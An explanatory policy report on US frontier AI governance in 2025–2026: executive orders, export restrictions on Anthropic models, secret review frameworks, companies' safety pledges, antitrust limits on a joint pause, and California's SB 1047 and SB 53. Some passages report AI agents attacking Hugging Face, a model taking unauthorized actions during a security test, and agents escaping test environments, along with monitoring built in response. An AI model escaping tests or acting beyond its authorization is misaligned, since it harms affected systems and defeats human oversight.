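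Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

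The other was a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

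The 30 days thus lead up to the release to selected partners, which can come earlier than the public launch.

| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model |
| Whether companies must take part | Yes | No |
| Which models it covers | At first, those above a published computing threshold | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities |
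| Who sets the threshold | The Secretary of Commerce | The director of the NSA |
| Main dangers in view | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |

The 2026 order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing or approval system for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not have created one through this order anyway, because it relies on no specific statute that would support mandatory licensing, and courts would quickly have stopped an attempt to impose it without one.

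### How the government made Anthropic withdraw two models

Ten days after the order, the government found another way to take a model off the market. On June 12, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

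The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration that had turned up a few minor, known software flaws, and found that other public models could discover them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that an unnamed official emphasized different points to Axios, saying that the administration had asked Anthropic to hold the models back, that Anthropic had not agreed, and that the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

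Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The bureau can do this without a public rule or warning. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for this letter novel and uncertain.

The regulation that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the letter covered nearly all foreigners. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it, since a customer types a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself amount to its "release", and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

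Commerce could answer that foreign companies can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. The Harvard essay argues that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with much labor, from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as an export. It concludes that giving foreigners access to a model should not count as an export either, because distillation is also difficult.

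Commerce might also have been able to control the models as listed items under the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, but the administration gave up that option when it repealed the Biden-era rule in May 2025. The repeal may have weakened the administration's legal position when it later wanted to restrict a model.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23. The dispute lost most of its urgency when Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

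### From a voluntary framework to something like licensing

Other companies were soon affected. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress article, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

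Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as an answer to whether the government was singling out Anthropic or setting a policy for the whole industry. It had been reasonable to suspect that Anthropic was being singled out, since it was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, likewise called the result an involuntary preapproval system. Conner argues that OpenAI's consent meant little because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

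Conner also calls the directive a stark contradiction of the June order. It contradicted the order in practice but not legally, because the disclaimer limits what section 3 of the order authorizes, and Commerce acted under export-control law. The order's promise not to create licensing therefore didn't protect companies from an agency using a different legal authority.

Many technology companies had backed Trump because they expected light regulation. By late June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style rules. They had reason to, since the 2023 order had involved paperwork under published thresholds and no company had lost a product because of it.

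### The secret framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the order's August 1 deadline and then kept it secret. Officials reviewed it with companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that only participating companies would get the details. Forlini (2026), in Fortune the same day, described several major technology companies traveling to Washington for the review.

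Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against abuses of executive power, asked for the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the government had not disclosed the framework's contents, the companies involved or the legal basis. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported in mid-September that the government's first response was 132 pages that revealed very little.

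Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and the documents naming the trusted partners. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one was a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged or internal deliberation. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

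Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had sent a letter asking the White House to publish the secret framework. Pressure had grown after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists basic questions that nobody outside the process could answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain's institute, which depends on companies letting it test models before release. An American president could cut off much of that access without any decision by the British government.

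Keeping the text secret also prevents outsiders from judging the framework's durability. Officials could shorten the review period, exempt a favored company or stop applying the framework without changing the public record.

### Whether the earlier policy survived

Biden's policy arguably survived its repeal. Under both presidents, the federal government tried to learn what the most capable models could do before their public release. CAISI's testing continued without a break from the 2024 agreements into 2026. By the time of the June order, the leading developers were used to showing the government their models early, a practice that began under Biden.

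The evidence for a new policy is stronger. Trump signed the June order 498 days after the revocation, in response to a particular model's hacking abilities. The order's opening section praises his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that its predecessor had placed on AI developers. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, reads the order as an attempt to reconcile that dislike of regulation with recognizing that the government could not ignore serious national security risks.

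The division of work also suggests that the 2026 policy did not grow out of the earlier one. CAISI would have been the natural body to run a continuation of the earlier policy, but the order gives the central decision to the NSA. It mentions NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as the channel for consulting the Secretary of Commerce.

Even if Biden had never signed his order, Mythos would still have alarmed the people responsible for government computer systems, and the NSA and the export-control laws would still have existed. Something like the events of June 2026 would probably have followed. There might have been no CAISI, and the government would have had less practice at testing models, but neither CAISI nor that practice was essential to what the government did.

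The new measures also did not restore what the revocation had removed. The June 2026 order does not compel companies to tell the federal government about training runs, the security of model weights or large computing clusters. It does not mention loss of human control, which the 2023 order named as a separate danger.

Executive Order 14110 therefore counts as reversed in a record of durability. Its testing institute survived, as did a weaker version of its guidance for agencies, but its compulsory reporting did not. A related function returned in 2026, after a different problem made it attractive to a president who had rejected the original.

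That return gave some comfort to safety advocates, many of whom had long wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous release, but few had wanted it in this form. Transformer objected that Commerce had acted after the launch, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Before the directive, the James Madison Institute had warned that a regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power.

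The 2026 measures are as easy to undo as the 2023 order was. Commerce has already lifted one export restriction within weeks of imposing it. Even the part of the program that depends on Congress, the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities (GOLD EAGLE), relied on statutory protections due to lapse on September 30, 2026, as Protect Democracy (2026) pointed out in a memorandum to the court. Conner wants Congress to replace the whole arrangement with a law that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

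## Voluntary pledges by AI companies

AI companies made voluntary promises at the White House three months before Biden signed his executive order. Trump could revoke the order because it was a president's instruction to federal agencies, but only the companies could withdraw their promises, and none appears to have formally done so. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped a stronger promise of its own, to stop training models if it could not make them safe enough. No government told it to, and its chief executive was the same one who had adopted the promise.

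### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven companies made the first promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Each company committed to:

1. test its models with internal and external red teams, for dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behavior;
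2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by its own staff;
4. reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. report its models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests to the public;
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
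8. support work on major problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people to understand AI and benefit from it.

None of the eight commitments explicitly required a company to hold back a model that failed its tests. The July version also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own best model, which brought in companies that were well behind the frontier.

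The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and they set no end date. Congress has not passed a law covering those issues, so the commitments still apply under their own terms, unless a state law such as SB 53 counts as regulation that ends them.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies made a second set of promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 original signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China, now known as Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.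 The Seoul text set no date on which the promises would lapse.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with a safety framework by early 2026. On that count, at least four of the 16 original signatories still had none a year after the Paris summit, their deadline.

Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the repeal of Biden's order did not undo the White House commitments. This is weak evidence that the commitments were durable, because a company that wants to ignore a vague promise with no penalty attached has little reason to renounce it. Renouncing it would attract news coverage that neglecting it usually would not.

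### How far companies kept the White House commitments

In an October 2025 study, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. For the commitment on model weights, the indicators were whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. With 16 companies, that made 480 scores. Two team members scored each one separately, using only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

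OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, with 13 percent. The published paper gives the average score as 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its results.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon can only have met one each. The paper gives the average as 22.9 percent in one place, but 17 percent fits the individual scores.

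Some of the high scores mean little. The average for watermarking and similar methods was 92 percent, but half of the companies got most of those points because they did not make models that produce sound or images. Every company reported what its models could do, but these reports also help advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

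The study measures what companies disclosed, so it can understate their compliance. Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reason to keep its defenses against theft secret. A score of zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so the company may still have done what it promised.

The method can also score companies too highly. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The scores also cannot show what a company would have done without the promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the promises fitted the first group's existing business better.

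The study's largest limitation for judging durability is its cutoff date, 20 days before Trump took office. It therefore cannot show whether companies tried less hard to keep their promises after the administration that had asked for them left.

Reporters had found uneven compliance even earlier. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that companies' reward programs for finding flaws excluded many problems with the models themselves, and that OpenAI's program excluded model problems altogether. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer the commitment was so vague that such a program arguably still complied. Vague wording helps a promise last because almost nothing a company does will clearly break it.

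### Anthropic's promise to pause

Safety frameworks can be more exact. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It made if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. It left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as the technology developed.

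The original framework also said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The later versions changed both this promise and the exceptions to it.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
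|---|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic lacks the safeguards it considers necessary | It pauses training | It does not train or deploy the model | It need not pause, except in two situations that depend on competitors |
| If a competitor is less careful | It may loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency" | It may lower its safeguards if the competitor is about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones | The strongest safeguards are only recommendations for the whole industry |

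The second row shows that Anthropic had weakened the promise well before 2026. In the first version, the emergency had to be something like a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, an ordinary rival with weaker safeguards was enough, although Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund note that this exception was in a footnote, and that many people thought the promise was binding.

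The third version reversed the starting point. Anthropic had previously promised strong safeguards and reserved the right to lower them. It now promises weaker ones, and will add to them if it has a clear lead or if its competitors do the same. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the two situations in which the company will still delay a highly capable model:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
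- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The appendix contains no promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Safety advocates most wanted a company to stop in that situation. Anthropic wrote that the situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

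The new policy also reduced other duties. Under the old policy, the next security level would have required the company to protect model weights from state-level attackers, but the new policy includes that standard only in its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Its old policy required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In a February 10 entry in its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Version 3.0 took effect 14 days later with a single, higher threshold, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing does not prove a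 motive, and Anthropic had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. But the company could raise the threshold without outside approval just as a model came close to it.

Anthropic had also relaxed its commitments in several earlier revisions. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into use, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Each change may have been reasonable, since rushing can make tests worse, but together they show how easily a company can adjust a promise when keeping it becomes difficult.

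The promise to pause lasted 889 days, almost twice as long as Biden's executive order. In the terms used for government measures, Anthropic reversed the promise and diluted the wider framework. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any safeguard already in use. It must now also publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its riskier internal models as well as its public ones, and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report.

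### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

In a post on the new version, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old policy had worked in some ways. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU had followed with laws that require such frameworks.

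The thresholds turned out to be much blurrier than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it make the case to rivals and governments for acting together, but the uncertain results made that case weak.

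The political climate had also turned against regulation, and the highest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. The company could have nominally met its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to reach, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

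Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promise was worth anything. They asked why anyone else would make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep one.

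Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about that than to keep a promise it would not follow.

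They still objected that a company that breaks a pause commitment attracts much more attention than one that publishes a report calling the risk high and launches anyway. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and said it could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. If the real problem is that no company can act alone, they argued, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

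If the footnote meant that the promise had never really bound Anthropic, as the defense of the change holds, then dropping it mattered less than it appeared from the headlines. But then people also had less reason to rely on the promise during the two and a half years when they did.

### What other companies changed

OpenAI had added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

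OpenAI has also pledged to pause development at the "critical" level of danger, the highest in its framework, until it can build better controls. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may have been the first test of this pledge. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the critical level. OpenAI did not confirm that it had. Under a pledge like this, the company itself decides when the condition has been met.

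The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published the broadest comparison, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that four of the nine, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had once promised to stop development if a model came close to a set danger threshold, and had since diluted or dropped that promise. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the panel called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that some of the newer policies make a company's actions depend on what its competitors do.

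The grades for safety frameworks alone ran from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, and its F suggests that it had done little to keep that promise 17 months after the deadline. The company objected that the index penalizes developers of open-weight models, to which businesses can add their own safety controls.

Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several of its reviewers share its worries. The reviewers also relied mainly on public documents, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The grades are therefore a matter of judgment. The finding about pause commitments is easier to check because the old and new wording is public, and it is clearly right in Anthropic's case. The overall grades do not reflect this change well, since Anthropic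 had a C+ both before and after it dropped its pause commitment.

### Pauses that no promise required

Within six months of that change, Anthropic did pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July 2026. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic disclosed the pause around the start of September. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing a second time because its agents had again escaped a test environment.

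OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior and automatically halts the work if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

According to Nolan, OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face, a research prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. But OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype, so it gave up less than it would have by canceling a launch.

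These cases are evidence that companies will sometimes slow down without a law, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of pledges. Anthropic's policy no longer required it to pause when it did, though the company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. Both companies stopped training only after their models had attacked or interfered with real systems, and each decided for itself how long to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

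### Why companies hesitate to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies both think that slowing down together would be safer. If only one slows, it loses customers, investors and staff, while the other takes the lead and builds the dangerous model anyway. Each company therefore does better by continuing, whether or not its rival slows, and both end up in a race that neither wanted.

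The best-known attempt to get AI labs to pause by appeal alone was a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the fact that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

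In June 2026, less than four months after it dropped its own pause commitment, Anthropic called for a joint commitment. Dawn (2026) reported that the company wanted several well-resourced labs to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would oversee it. Each lab would also need a way to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic wrote that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which lab was ahead.

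Many employees agreed, and the following month more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, such as ways to verify compliance, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

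A joint pause with verification would remove much of the competitive pressure that weakened the individual promises. It would also turn separate company policies into an agreement between competitors, which American law treats very differently.

### The antitrust problem with a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them. The standard examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. A pause would be an agreement among AI companies to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could well see it as a limit on output.

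How large the risk is depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers hear about the result. They pause work on similar models, everyone investigates the danger, and work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. The scheme comes in several forms:

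- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. The legal risk is small, because without an agreement there is no case under section 1.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- The companies sign a formal agreement to pause. This runs the greatest risk of per se condemnation.

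Features such as firm commitments, notification, inspection and consequences for cheating would make a pause hold, but they would also prove in court that an agreement exists. A company can reduce its legal risk by weakening its promise, but then its rivals have less reason to trust it.

Safety might not be an accepted defense either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who were never the companies' customers. But even company lawyers who expect to win have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the actual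 loss. Banks that joined a climate alliance had already faced similar antitrust threats.

Other lawyers see more room for companies to work together on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow this, with different degrees of protection. His argument is partly compatible with Felstead's, since shared testing or research is much easier to defend than an agreement to stop.

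### The September 2026 lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the talks, and that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposal. Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a law. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

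Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an injunction.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. Executives who openly raise the legal problem may therefore give plaintiffs evidence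 to use against them.

According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their case has a weak point, because they must prove an agreement, and four executives who publicly support the same idea may not have made one.

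The companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, though they had little prospect of getting one. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and frequent critic of technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would let them collaborate free of antitrust law. The administration's reply, which gave Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* its title, implied that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors.

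The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) consulted a politically mixed group of antitrust specialists in November, and almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption either. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Most preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a particular plan.

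Felstead also favors guidance as a practical step, but he considers a statute the cleanest solution. If a law required developers to stop when their models crossed a danger threshold, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

Guidance is quicker, but it would be an unstable basis for a long pause. One of the Chamber's experts preferred it to a statute because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it when it goes out of date, but a new administration could also withdraw it for political reasons halfway through a pause. Even while in force, it would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

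## State laws on frontier AI and the attempts to override them

AI companies that want to slow down together would face less legal risk if a statute required them to. Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, but three states have. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Each law requires something like the companies' voluntary safety frameworks.

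None of the three states has repealed its law. But California and New York both enacted much weaker laws than their legislatures had first passed, and federal politicians have tried at least five times since 2025 to override state AI laws.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first California bill, in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's executive order, if the computing cost more than $100 million. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), put duties on developers at several stages:

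1. Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol.
2. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model.
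3. Every year from 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance.
4. After a safety incident, the developer had 72 hours to report it.

The state would also have set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee these rules. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offense.

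Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large system.

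### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for a report on how to regulate frontier models, and Wiener wrote SB 53 partly to carry out their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing two days before the legislature finished work on the bill, calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". These duties remained:

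- **Safety frameworks.** A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, secures its model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
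- **Transparency reports.** Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. The largest ones have to include a summary of their risk assessments.
- **Incident reports.** Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
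- **Whistleblower protection.** Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation.
- **Penalties.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

California's SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability and yearly audits, its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and its oversight board. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it manages risk, but sets no standard for how well it must do so.

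Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047, that it neglected small, specialized models, doesn't explain these cuts. SB 53 does even less about such models, because it uses the same computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues. His change of mind would be easier to explain by how little SB 53 demanded. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

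Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 while it was moving through the legislature. According to the committee's analysis, they did this to meet opponents' concerns:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.
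- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. A state department now makes recommendations to the legislature instead.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Lawmakers strengthened the bill in at least one way, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk to 50 deaths from the 100 given in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

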